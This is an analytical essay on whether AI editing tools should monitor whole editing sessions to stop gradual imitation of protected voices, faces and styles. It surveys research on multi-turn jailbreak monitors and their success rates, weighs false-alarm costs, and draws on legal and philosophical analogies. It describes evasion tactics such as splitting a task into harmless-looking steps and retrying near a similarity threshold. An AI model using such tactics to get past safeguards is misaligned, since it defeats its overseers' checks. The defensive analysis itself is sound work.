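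The test of TrajSafe used 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios of about four steps each, with another language model playing the user. When TrajSafe monitored the open model Llama 3.1 8B, the share of malicious conversations that produced harmful answers fell from 86.4% to 9.9%. With the best rival, a safety classifier from OpenAI, the share was 29.6%. The assistant wrongly refused in 17 of the harmless conversations with TrajSafe, 13 with no monitor and 81 with the OpenAI classifier.

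TrajSafe's lead comes from its training rather than its access to the history, since the rival classifiers also read the full conversation. An earlier version of the same monitor, trained on the available responses but not yet on choosing among them, left 40.9% of malicious conversations harmful.

In the narrator's case, the useful option is for the assistant to ask the producer whether she wants the voice to sound like anyone in particular, which she could answer in a few seconds. She could lie, but her answer would be on record. TrajSafe intervened on about 5% of turns in harmless conversations. If that rate held in a thirty-turn editing session, an innocent user would get one or two interventions.

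Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do without a separate monitor and train the assistant itself to write a short assessment before each answer. It first looks for eleven warning signs, including gradual escalation and splitting up a task. Then it sets out an innocent explanation of the conversation and a malicious one, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. Finally it gives the conversation an overall score:

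| Score | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Answer |
| 2 | Sensitive but harmless | Answer |
| 3 | Heading somewhere harmful | Answer with caution |
| 4 | Disguised harmful request | Decline |
| 5 | Openly harmful request | Decline |

Miah and colleagues tested it against seven methods of multi-turn attack. Their average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best rival. The assistant still fully answered 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, about the same as before the training, while that rival answered 53.1%.

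The assistant detected at least one warning sign in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns during attacks, and in almost none of the turns in harmless conversations. I expect the signs to separate the two less clearly in an editing tool. Ordinary editing is gradual and splits a task into parts, so two of the eleven signs describe what every user does. The paired explanations might transfer better, because the system would have to consider that the same edits could come from an innocent user or from one targeting a protected voice, likeness or style.

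### Forecasting where the conversation is going

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAST, a system that predicts harm before it appears in a conversation. After each turn, RECAST estimates the probability that the conversation will first become harmful in one turn, in two, in three, or not within three. If the first three probabilities are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15, the probability of harm within three turns is 0.60, and the system issues a warning if its threshold is 0.50. It bases its estimates on the latest turns, combined with older ones that have become relevant again, and on how that combination changes.

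The researchers trained RECAST on 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful. It predicted 88.3% of harmful outcomes, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. Raising the alarm threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut false alarms from 18.6% to 9.8%, but it also lowered detection from 91.8% to 85.7% and shortened the average warning from 3.32 turns to 2.07.

The system caught more of the harmful conversations when they were longer, but it also raised more false alarms. In conversations of up to three turns, it caught 79.4% of harmful cases and raised false alarms in 5.3% of harmless ones. In conversations of eight turns or more, those rates rose to 93.2% and 19.3%. The false alarm rate also varied by subject, from 2.4% for misinformation and hate to 24.6% for privacy violations. Privacy is arguably the closest of the seven subjects to the use of someone's likeness.

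The forecasts were good, but they were less effective as a defence. When Lin and colleagues used the warnings to stop live attacks on three models, the attacks' average success rate fell only from 71.5% to 45.9%. Adding a conventional safety classifier lowered it to 40.4%.

RECAST is a learned version of the projection rule in the narrator example, which simply extended the recent trend. RECAST can handle conversations that don't move in a straight line, but it needs thousands of labelled examples. There appears to be no comparable set of editing sessions, some that approach a likeness and some that only look as if they do.

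### How far to trust the results

These are the main results for the four systems that track a conversation's risk. The first three rows are for 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, and the last is an average over three models.

| System | Attacks that succeed undefended | With the best rival | With the system | Harmless cases refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THRD | 86.7% | 17.5% | 1.6% | 18.8% (16.0% undefended) |
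| TrajSafe | 86.4% | 29.6% | 9.9% | 11.6% (8.9% undefended) |
| TRACE | 74.9% | 31.4% | 14.5% | 6.7% (7.0% undefended) |
| RECAST | 71.5% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 12.3% |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because each team used different attacks and harmless cases. The THRD row covers one attack, X-Teaming, on one set of harmful requests. THRD was the best of the rival systems compared with RECAST, but it did much worse there than in its developers' own tests. With THRD protecting Llama 3 8B, Ma and colleagues report X-Teaming success rates of 1.6% and 0.2% on two sets of requests, while Lin and colleagues found 45.9%.

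Without a defence, the attack succeeded slightly less often in the second study, so it wasn't stronger there. Lin and colleagues used different harmful requests, may have set up THRD differently, and had their own system to promote. Still, the gap between 2% and 46% is a good reason to discount any detection rate measured only by the monitor's developers.

The false-alarm figures for THRD and TRACE have a different weakness. They come from single harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They measure whether each system overreacts to alarming words, but not how often it would interrupt a long, innocent conversation. Guo and colleagues tested whole conversations, but only short ones.

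Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, note that multi-turn safety tests commonly run for three to ten turns. They tested three open models for much longer, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user. The share of safe responses fell from 85–100% at the first response to 15–44% at the fifty-first. They used only two harmful requests, so the exact figures may not generalise. But the fall was large in every case, which supports keeping the monitor outside the model that is talking to the user.

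Almost none of these tests cover editing sessions as long as thirty or forty turns. RECAST's false alarms already rose as conversations lengthened from three turns to eight, and nobody seems to have measured how far they would rise by turn thirty.

### What a likeness monitor would need

*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), the nearest published work on resemblance, describes tests that measure, after each edit in a series, whether a face still belongs to the person in the original picture. The same tests could measure whether a face was coming to resemble someone else's, if the software compared each version with a picture of that other person. No published study appears to have tried this, or to have reported how often such a monitor would catch a gradual approach or raise a false alarm.

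A likeness monitor needs reference samples of every person it protects, unlike a weapons monitor, which can learn what dangerous instructions look like in general. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) describes the usual procedure for voices. The software averages the embeddings of one or more verified recordings of a person, then calculates the cosine similarity between that average and the embedding of the new clip.

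Current voice products mostly use matching to check consent. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech generator whose developer requires a live reading, like ElevenLabs's, for professional clones but only a statement of consent for instant ones. The developer has no specific policy on public figures' voices beyond consent, and it never stores speaker embeddings. Not storing them is good for customers' privacy, but a provider that wanted to catch accidental or gradual imitation would have to keep a permanent collection of famous people's voices.

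The larger the collection of voices, the more accurate the matching has to be. Software might wrongly match a new voice to any given person once in 10,000 comparisons. If the errors are independent, a new voice checked against 10,000 people would then have a 63% chance of being wrongly matched to at least one of them. To keep that chance to 1%, the software could make only about one false match per million comparisons.

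The sequential test has the same problem. If the provider runs it against 10,000 actors and wants false alarms in no more than 1% of sessions overall, it can allow a false alarm rate of only one in a million for each actor. The alarm threshold rises from 4.5 to ln 900,000, or about 13.7, and the test needs 34 edits in a row that move closer to the actor's voice, instead of 12. The producer's voice would have reached the output check's limit long before the 34th edit.

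Designed voices may also be less varied than their descriptions suggest. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) generated 120 voices from written profiles that combined pitch, pace, timbre, expression, accent and delivery, then used speaker-matching software to select a varied set of only 50. The software compared the voices only with one another. But if many different descriptions lead to similar voices, a chance resemblance to one real person could set off a monitor repeatedly.

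Image editors can change a face without being asked to. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) shows a session in which a chef's appearance began to drift at the first edit and had changed substantially by the tenth, although the instructions didn't call for it. The version of the editor used had no special training to preserve identity. A monitor that recorded every movement toward or away from a famous face would attribute such changes to the user.

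Style is the hardest to match, because no single picture can serve as the reference. A provider could compare an output with an artist's whole portfolio, but it would first have to decide which shared features belong to the artist and which to the genre.

Most published error rates are for related tasks, such as recognising famous characters (GPT-4V) or rating how similar two pictures are (CopyJudge). The provider needs to know how often its software misjudges borderline synthetic voices, using listeners' judgments of whom they hear as the standard. An error rate for matching clear recordings of real speakers doesn't measure that either, so the provider would probably have to run the test itself.

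### Most alarms would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a provider has a million editing sessions, and the user is deliberately targeting a protected voice, face or work in 1 of every 1,000. The monitor detects 90% of those and raises false alarms in 2% of the others.

If 1,000 out of a million sessions target a protected voice, likeness or style, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 900 targeting sessions and 19,980 innocent ones. Only 4.3% of the flagged sessions, or about one in 23, would involve targeting.

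The studies of harmful content don't show this effect, because about half of their test cases were harmful. The prompt monitor for picture stories did very well on equal numbers of hateful and harmless stories, but if 1 session in 1,000 were harmful, about 95% of its alarms would be wrong. Its false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since two errors in 110 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 6%.

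The next table shows how the result changes with the monitor and the share of users who are targeting someone. The second row uses the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's weapons classifier, and the third uses RECAST's average results.

| Targeting sessions | Detection | False alarms | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
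| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.05% | 900 | about 500 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88.3% | 12.3% | 883 | 122,877 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 2% | 18,000 | 19,600 | 48% |

Even if the monitor in the first row caught every targeting session, the share of correct flags would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. To make half of the flags correct, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.09%.

The share of targeting sessions is unknown and surely differs between products. A tool for making celebrity parodies would have far more of them than one for retouching holiday photographs. A provider could estimate the share by having people review a random sample of sessions, but if the share were 1 in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 would contain only about five.

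A second check can remove many of the wrong flags, as in Anthropic's two-stage design. If the provider passes the 20,880 flagged sessions to an output check that also detects 90% of targeting sessions and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones, and the two checks err independently, 810 correct flags and about 400 wrong ones remain, so two in three are correct. In practice the errors would overlap, because someone whose natural taste is close to a famous voice is likely to set off both the monitor that tracks the edits and the check on the output.

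## Arguments for and against judging the whole sequence

The case for judging the whole sequence is mainly that users can evade a rule that looks at one request at a time, and that small steps add up. AI companies and researchers have mostly applied these ideas to weapons, fraud and other dangerous content. The numbered arguments in this section are reconstructions that apply these ideas, and the objections to them, to voices, likenesses and styles.

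### The argument from evasion

Askell and colleagues hint at this argument when they recommend thinking about policies because users may split up a harmful task. For likenesses, it could run as follows:

1. A refusal policy on likenesses exists to prevent a result, namely a recognisable copy of someone's voice or face.
2. If the policy judges each request alone, a user can get that result through requests that all pass.
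3. A policy that users can get round so easily fails in its purpose.
4. The policy therefore has to judge the whole sequence.

The first premise is true of most likeness rules, but a provider may also want to refuse a stated plan to impersonate someone, even if the result would be a poor imitation.

The second premise has good support. People can produce a recognisable face just by picking from screens of faces, and splitting up a task is also an effective way to get dangerous text. Guo and colleagues gave three models the same malicious goals, first in a single request and then over several turns. The share of harmful results rose from about 10% to 86% with Llama 3.1 8B, from under 1% to 42% with Qwen3-4B and from zero to 14% with GPT-5-mini. They chose goals that naturally take at least three stages, so the difference would probably be smaller for a random sample of harmful requests.

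The third premise is too strong, because a rule that stops only casual users still prevents some harm, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude needn't act as if it were the last line of defence. The conclusion is a bigger problem, because output-level review doesn't examine the sequence either, yet it still catches the finished copy.

Someone who favours trajectory-level review can rightly reply that an output check is weak near its limit, because users can keep trying until a version passes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is a similarity of 0.80, that a voice's true similarity to an actor's is 0.82, and that the software's scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.03. Each version has about a 25% chance of scoring below 0.80. A user who makes ten slightly different versions has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, if the errors are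 independent. A user who deliberately stops at 0.79 has kept to the rule, and if 0.79 is too close, the provider should lower the limit.

Errors on nearly identical recordings would tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be lower. A provider still has a good reason to track how many similar versions it has just withheld. This modest form of trajectory-level review requires a short record of scores, and the provider doesn't need to infer what the user wants.

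The other reply is that a user can export the narrator's voice at 0.76 and take the last step elsewhere. A rule that projected the trend forward could refuse that export, but the user could then leave at 0.60, or wherever the rule allowed, and do a little more of the work alone. A rule inside one product cannot prevent this and can only change how much of the work the product does.

A provider's responsibility for a copy depends partly on how much of the copying its product does. Askell and colleagues consider how much difference Claude's help makes and whether Claude causes the harm directly. They think a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. By that standard, a provider is less responsible for a copy that someone completes with other tools than for one that its own product completes. The chance that a user will finish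 the copy elsewhere is therefore a weak reason to refuse a version that is within the limit, unless the user has said what the last step will be.

### The argument from aggregation

The second argument doesn't depend on anyone trying to evade a rule:

1. Some limits apply to a total, and a series of acts can exceed them even though no single act does.
2. A rule that judges each act alone can't enforce such a limit.
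3. Resemblance to a protected target is a total of this kind, built up from many edits.
4. A provider therefore has to add up the edits.

The third premise fits Sobel's account of style, in which choices that nobody owns separately may be protected in combination. But the finished picture contains the whole combination, so a reviewer can see it without knowing the order of the choices. Whether the conclusion follows depends on whether the latest output already shows what the edits add up to. Bank deposits, police surveillance and statistics help to test this, because people in those areas have had to add up small acts.

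### Structured cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone could deposit $49,500 without triggering a report by depositing $9,900 on each of five days. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to split up transactions like this "for the purpose of evading" the requirement. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

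Each deposit, like each edit to the narrator's voice, looks harmless by itself, and the series is what matters. But a bank teller who sees only the fifth deposit, of $9,900, can't know about the other $39,600, so the bank needs a record to find the total. The fifteenth version of the narrator's voice reflects all fifteen edits, so the provider can measure their combined effect from that version alone.

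The law also doesn't limit how much cash anyone may deposit. It protects the government's right to a report. A closer equivalent for generated voices would be a rule against evading a disclosure requirement, such as a label saying the voice is synthetic. The law therefore offers little support for refusing the fifteenth edit.

A pattern of small deposits does not by itself make someone guilty. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority observed that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A person might make small deposits for fear that a bank's report would attract burglars, or to hide wealth from a former spouse. The Court required proof that defendants knew structuring was illegal. Congress soon removed that requirement, but prosecutors must still prove that the person knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it. An AI provider that copied this law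 would need evidence of a user's purpose before acting on a run of small edits.

### The mosaic theory of police surveillance

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) explains that courts traditionally examined each step of an investigation separately and found no search unless at least one step was a search. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a case in which police had tracked a man's car by GPS for 28 days. It held that the tracking as a whole was a search, even though following him on any one trip would not have been. Kerr called this approach the mosaic theory. Five justices expressed some support for it when the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones*.

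The appeals court reasoned that a series of trips can reveal something that no single trip does. An observer learns little about a woman from one visit to a gynaecologist, but might infer that she is pregnant if she visits a baby shop a few weeks later. Judge David Sentelle disagreed, arguing that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy on a public road and that "[t]he sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero" (quoted in Lawfare).

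Sentelle's objection doesn't work against adding up edits, because each of the narrator's edits raises the similarity score by 0.04, which is too small to matter alone but more than zero.

Kerr himself raises the more troublesome objection that courts would struggle to decide which acts to group together. If police track a car for five days, give up, and track it for three more days some years later, is that one period of eight days or two short ones? If a GPS device switches on for an hour a day over 28 days, is that 28 days of tracking or 28 hours? Kerr also asks whether a mosaic has a "half-life", so that older observations gradually stop counting. He would rather have courts rule that certain steps are always searches.

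A provider that judges whole sequences also has to decide when a new one begins. The producer might return to the narrator's voice after six months, start a second project from version 9, or send the file to a sound engineer with a different account. Any of these could count as the same sequence or a new one. An output check avoids this problem because it gives a file the same score regardless of its history.

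The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) has since moved away from counting days. *Chatrie v. United States* concerned police access to two hours of a robbery suspect's location history, stored by Google. The government argued that obtaining data for so short a period was not a search. The Court disagreed, writing that it had never treated the Fourth Amendment as applying only once an intrusion "goes too far". It added that a six-hour limit would encourage an officer to request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

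The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the *Chatrie* decision may be the practical end of the mosaic theory. That may be right for location records, where the Constitution now applies however little data police collect. But the Court was still worried about accumulation. It stressed that officers could choose their two hours from a record of nearly everywhere a person had been, and it protected even the smallest extract because the full record was so large.

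The comparison between surveillance and editing has a more basic flaw. Surveillance is harmful because it pieces scattered clues together to reveal private facts. The actor's voice is already famous, so the user learns no secret by approaching it. The provider is closer to conducting surveillance, because it keeps a record of everything the user tried.

### Privacy budgets

Statisticians explicitly add up small disclosures. Suppose a hospital answers questions about its patients' records but adds random noise to each answer so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. Under differential privacy with a limit of ε, one person's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the record can make an answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

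If someone asks many questions, the limits add up:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

Twenty questions at 0.1 each therefore add up to as much as 2, so one person's record could make a particular set of answers up to e², or about 7.4, times as likely, although each answer alone revealed almost nothing. To prevent this, the hospital sets a total budget and stops answering once the questions have used it up. It may have to refuse a twenty-first question that it would have answered if it had been asked first.

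This is the clearest example of a justified refusal that depends entirely on what came before. A provider could imitate it by giving each user a budget of movement toward any protected target, but the differences are large:

- The budget protects a secret, and a famous voice is no secret to be leaked.
- An analyst can't give information back, so the budget never recovers. A user can move the voice away from the actor's. Ten edits toward the actor followed by ten away could use up a budget and leave the voice where it started.
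- The twentieth answer doesn't show how much the first nineteen revealed, which is why the hospital has to keep count. The twentieth version of a voice does show how close it has come.

In all three comparisons, people keep a running total because the latest act doesn't show how much has accumulated. The latest version of a likeness usually does show how closely it resembles the person, so the argument for judging the whole sequence is weaker for detecting resemblance than it first appears. The argument is stronger for working out the producer's purpose. A question about the actor's accent at edit 2, a complaint about his fee at edit 6 and a request for "his sort of pause" at edit 11 may together show what the producer wants, although the finished audio contains none of these remarks.

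### Which edit may a provider refuse?

An ancient Greek puzzle, the sorites or paradox of the heap, seems to show that no series of small edits can ever go wrong. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains aren't a heap either. The version for voices is:

1. The starting voice is acceptable.
2. If one version is acceptable, so is another that listeners can't tell apart from it.
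3. Each edit is so small that listeners can't tell the new version from the last.
4. Every version is therefore acceptable, including a perfect copy of the actor's voice.

A user could put this as a complaint: if no single edit was wrong, which one may the provider refuse?

The argument proves too much, because it would rule out output checks, copyright's test of substantial similarity and every speed limit, as well as trajectory-level review. The third premise is also false of many editing sessions, since users normally ask for changes they can hear. A patient user could make it true by asking for changes too small to hear, but then the second premise must be false.

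Philosophers disagree about how it is wrong. Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), argues that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On that view there is a last acceptable version, but nobody can identify it by listening. Kit Fine proposed in 1975 that a vague word allows many precise readings. Each reading draws a line, though in a different place, so the second premise is false on all of them. Others think acceptability comes in degrees, so each use of the second premise is very nearly true, but the small errors add up over the series. A provider can reject the perfect copy under any of these views, but none of them specifies where to put the limit.

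Derek Parfit discussed the related problem of harms too small to notice in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the electric current to each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

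This helps to explain why the fifteenth edit can be objectionable even though it changes very little. Editing is in one way an easier case than Parfit's thousand torturers, because one person usually makes all the edits. That is closer to the earlier system Parfit used for comparison, in which each torturer gave one victim all thousand increases in pain, which was clearly wrong. Editing is also a harder case in another way, because the torturers know what they are doing, while a producer adjusting a voice by ear may not.

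Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), doubts that every step in such a series can be harmless. If a victim reports no pain at the start and severe pain at the end, the report must change at some step. Julia Nefsky has replied that there can be cases in which no single step makes a difference. For voices, a test with many listeners could largely avoid the dispute, because an edit that one person can't hear may make another think of the actor. If none of 100 listeners recognised the actor in the first version and 75 recognised him in the fifteenth, each edit would have added about five listeners on average.

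Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) offers the closest parallel to a series of edits. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, a change he can't feel, and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Each step seems worth taking. By the end he is rich but in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero. Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he gets there.

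For a provider, this means fixing the limit before the session starts and comparing every version with the protected voice rather than with the previous version. The limit will be somewhat arbitrary. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes defended such limits in a 1928 dissent, arguing that the law has to separate night from day and childhood from maturity even though each passes gradually into the other. A user stopped at 0.80 can fairly say that 0.81 would have been just as sensible, but the same objection would apply to a limit of 0.81.

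None of this requires the provider to judge the sequence. Doing so makes the sorites problem worse, because the provider has to draw a second arbitrary line. It must decide how many steps in one direction are too many, as well as how close is too close.

### Identical outputs with different histories

Trajectory-level review can refuse one user an output that another user receives. Suppose that two producers arrive at exactly the same audio file, which scores 0.78. One began by uploading a clip of the actor, and the other began with a recording of her brother. A policy that considers origin might withhold the first file and release the second. The objection is:

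1. A policy should treat like cases alike.
2. Identical files are alike in everything that matters to the person whose voice they resemble.
3. Trajectory-level review sometimes treats identical files differently.
4. Trajectory-level review is therefore unfair.

The natural reply is to reject the second premise, because it does not hold in copyright law. The law forbids copying but not coincidental similarity, so one of two identical pictures may infringe while the other does not.

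Whether this reply applies to voices depends on what the right protects. It applies fairly well to California's rule against imitating a famous voice, which requires deliberate imitation, and to Japan's right of publicity, which depends on the purpose of the use. In both places, the producer who uploaded the actor's clip is in a different legal position from the one who used her brother's voice.

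It works badly where the law depends mainly on whether people can identify someone. Listeners who recognise the actor in an advertisement would recognise him in either file, and he may lose the same work to both. In New York, for example, a model's natural resemblance to Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis didn't excuse an advertisement that used it to suggest her. Tennessee's law falls in between, because the publisher must know that the use is unauthorised. The brother's recording might protect the second producer at first, but much less once somebody had told her whose voice her narrator resembled.

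Suppose two users generate identical pictures in a living illustrator's style, but only one of them uploaded her portfolio without permission. Whether a policy should treat them differently depends on why the provider protects style. If the aim is to prevent cheap substitutes for her work, the two pictures do the same damage. But only the user who uploaded the portfolio has done what a provider concerned about unauthorized use of her work wants to prevent.

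Askell and colleagues list equal and fair treatment among the values Claude should weigh, and their exercise of imagining a thousand users suggests another answer to the objection. Claude should choose the best response to a context, which includes the conversation so far. A policy that gives the same response to every user with the same context is consistent, even if two users with matching final files get different responses because their histories differ.

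Consistency of this kind doesn't remove all the unfairness, because users reveal very different amounts. A producer who explains that she wants to avoid sounding like the actor reveals that she knows his voice, while one who is copying him may say nothing. If the provider counts the first producer's remark against her, users will learn to keep quiet. Under a sensible rule, the provider would use such a remark to help her move away from the actor's voice and would never refuse because of the remark alone.

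### The record as surveillance

Judging a sequence requires a person or system to look at the drafts. Askell and colleagues count "freedom from undue surveillance" among the values at stake, and drafts can reveal more than finished work. A user might be making a portrait of a dead parent, a former partner or a politician they despise, and never intend to show it to anyone.

The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so it doesn't stop a company from reading its customers' edits. But *Chatrie* supports the view that people can reasonably regard files as private even when a company stores them. The Court compared location history with emails, documents and photographs on Google's servers, which a user reasonably views as their own. Unfinished portraits seem at least as personal as those files.

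A log is also a record that others can demand. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says that the *Chatrie* decision may affect other warrants that look for a suspect in a large database, such as a demand for the identity of everyone who searched for certain words. A provider that scored every session against a list of famous people could receive a similar demand for everyone whose pictures had come close to a particular senator's face. Under *Chatrie*, the police would probably need a warrant, but the database would still exist.

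Google dealt with the problem more effectively. It stopped keeping location history on its servers and left the data on users' devices, so it now has none to hand over when served with a warrant. Providers of editing tools could similarly keep the edit history only while the session is open, or store a few recent scores and no pictures.

The strength of the privacy objection depends on the system's design. If an editing tool already uses earlier turns to interpret a request like "a bit more", users lose little privacy when it also checks those turns for resemblance. Keeping the turns for years, linking them across projects or having staff read them is much more intrusive. These measures would also be the most effective at catching an imitator who waits a week and opens a new session.

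### Freedom to work in a style

Moving toward a style is poor evidence of wrongdoing, because people learn styles by imitating them. Art students copy paintings, and a band that wants to play the blues listens to blues records until its own playing sounds right. A monitor that treated every step toward an established style as suspicious would interrupt ordinary learning.

The question is hard partly because "style" can mean different things. Sobel distinguishes the style of a genre, such as pointillism, from the style of one artist's work and from the attributes of a single picture. The reasons for restricting imitation get stronger as the style gets narrower, but a series of edits may pass through all three. A user who asks for dots of pure colour is imitating a genre. After twenty more requests, the image may resemble one painter's work, and after forty, a particular painting.

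Courts also have trouble deciding whether a case is about style. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" had infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". The majority said it was not letting anyone own a musical style or "groove". Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, dissenting, said the ruling let the Gaye family own a style. If appeals judges who could compare both songs disagreed on this question, a provider can't expect a monitor to decide it at turn 12.

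Artists can reply that a generator can produce in an afternoon what a human imitator would need years to learn to make, and Sobel reports that many people now find close imitation of an artist's overall look morally objectionable even when the compositions differ. These are good reasons for a provider to limit what it makes and sells, but they concern outputs, so they apply equally to a user who gets the imitation in one request.

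Free-speech law doesn't settle the matter, since the First Amendment, like the Fourth, restrains governments and not companies. Users can also switch to another tool. But if the few most popular tools all adopted the same rule, people would in practice have less freedom to work in a style than copyright law gives them. A provider that protects styles should therefore keep the rule narrow and apply it to recognisable combinations of features in the output, not to the direction in which a user's edits are heading.

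### Inferring purpose from a pattern

The user's purpose is the only thing an edit history can show that an output can't, so much of the case for reviewing whole sequences depends on how well anyone can infer that purpose. The American experience of inferring purpose from cash deposits is discouraging.

In *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), the US tax service's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the service's investigators had relied mainly on patterns of deposits to justify seizing people's money under the structuring law. In most cases they asked the owners for an explanation only after seizing it. In 54 investigations the owners gave realistic explanations, but in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the investigators had considered them.

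The government seized $17.1 million of lawfully obtained money in 231 cases. *Treasury Inspector General* (2017), a statement from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that had campaigned against the seizures, reports that the money was legally obtained in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations in which TIGTA could determine the source.

These figures show that a pattern meant to lead investigators to money launderers and other criminals led them mostly to people with legal income. The 91% of owners may still have been guilty of structuring, since the law also applies to legally earned money. In October 2014 the tax service stopped pursuing such cases except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in the financial year that ended just before the change to 22 in the next.

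A likeness monitor could fail in the same way, by correctly detecting that a voice is moving toward the actor's but misidentifying the reason. The deposit pattern was arguably better evidence than a series of voice edits would be, because few people have an ordinary reason to deposit $9,900 repeatedly, whereas lowering a narrator's pitch several times is normal work.

Asking users about their purpose before acting, as Guo and colleagues' monitor can, would avoid the tax investigators' worst mistake. Users can lie, but Askell and colleagues argue that even an unverified reason changes how likely an innocent explanation is, and that someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the harm. The provider must then take the answer seriously, which the investigators often seem not to have done.

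### The cost of stopping the wrong person

Over-refusal has costs beyond the interrupted session. Askell and colleagues count withheld information and legitimate business tasks left undone among the direct costs of an unhelpful response, and they worry that needless refusals weaken the case that safety and helpfulness are compatible. A provider should refuse on the strength of a history only if the harm it prevents outweighs these costs. If p is the probability that a flagged user is really targeting someone, H the harm of letting that user continue and C the cost of stopping an innocent one, refusal is worthwhile when

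p · H > (1 − p) · C

In the earlier example of a million sessions, the monitor flagged 900 users who were targeting someone and 19,980 who weren't. Refusing all the flagged users makes sense only if one imitation does more than 22 times as much harm as one wrongly stopped session. The difference could be that large, since an actor might lose a fee of several thousand dollars while an innocent user might lose an hour.

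But the comparison should count only the imitations that an output check would have missed. If an output check would have caught nine in ten of the 900, trajectory-level refusal stops only 90 more, and the required ratio rises to 222. Askell and colleagues give more weight to harms that are severe or hard to reverse, so a convincing voice clone for use in fraud might justify that ratio, but an unlicensed narrator in one documentary probably wouldn't.

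The calculation changes if the system asks the user a question instead of refusing. Suppose, as a guess, that a question burdens an innocent user one-fiftieth as much as a refusal and deters half of the imitators. Asking is then justified if an imitation does at least about nine times as much harm as wrongly stopping a session, even when the output check already catches most imitators. If the question deterred only one imitator in ten, the ratio would be about 44, still a fifth of what refusal requires.

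## Refusal rules tested on hard cases

A provider needs a rule for when to act before it can choose between asking the user a question and refusing. The four rules below use an invented similarity score from 0 to 1, with the protected line at 0.80, as in the narrator example.

- Request rule: refuse a request if its words name a protected target or ask for a copy of one. Deliver everything else, whatever it looks or sounds like.
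- Output rule: withhold an output if it scores 0.80 or more against any target in the provider's reference collection. Ignore the requests and the earlier outputs.
- Trajectory rule: refuse a turn if the record so far, both words and scores, makes it much likelier that the user is aiming at a protected target than that they aren't. Ignore how close the latest output is.
- Combined rule: deliver an output that scores below 0.75 without reading the history, and withhold one that scores above 0.85. From 0.75 to 0.85, read the history. Deliver if it shows an innocent source or movement away from the target, and withhold if it shows an attempt to copy. If it shows neither, use the 0.80 line.

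The combined rule has a band because the software's scores vary. If they have a standard deviation of 0.03, a voice whose true similarity is exactly 0.80 will score inside the band about 90% of the time. Outside the band, the combined rule and the output rule always agree.

| Case | Score | Request rule | Output rule | Trajectory rule | Combined rule | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
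| A designer drifts into a character she has never seen | 0.90 | delivers | withholds | refuses | withholds | withhold |
| A person's own voice resembles a star's | 0.83 | delivers | withholds | delivers | delivers | deliver |
| A user names an actor, then describes his features | 0.78 | refuses only the name | delivers | refuses | withholds | withhold |
| A user edits away from a near-copy | 0.84, falling | delivers | withholds | delivers | delivers | deliver |
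| A parodist wants people to recognise a politician | 0.88 | refuses | withholds | refuses | withholds | deliver |
| Edits approach a private person | no reference | delivers | delivers | delivers | delivers | withhold |
| A user wants an artist's manner but copies no work | 0.45 | refuses | delivers | refuses | delivers | depends on the provider's aim |
| A user makes the parts in separate sessions | 0.50 each | delivers | delivers | delivers | delivers | withhold the finished copy |

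The combined rule does well here partly because three of the invented scores fall inside its band. If the person's own voice scored 0.90, the combined rule would withhold it, just as the output rule does.

### The designer and the unfamiliar character

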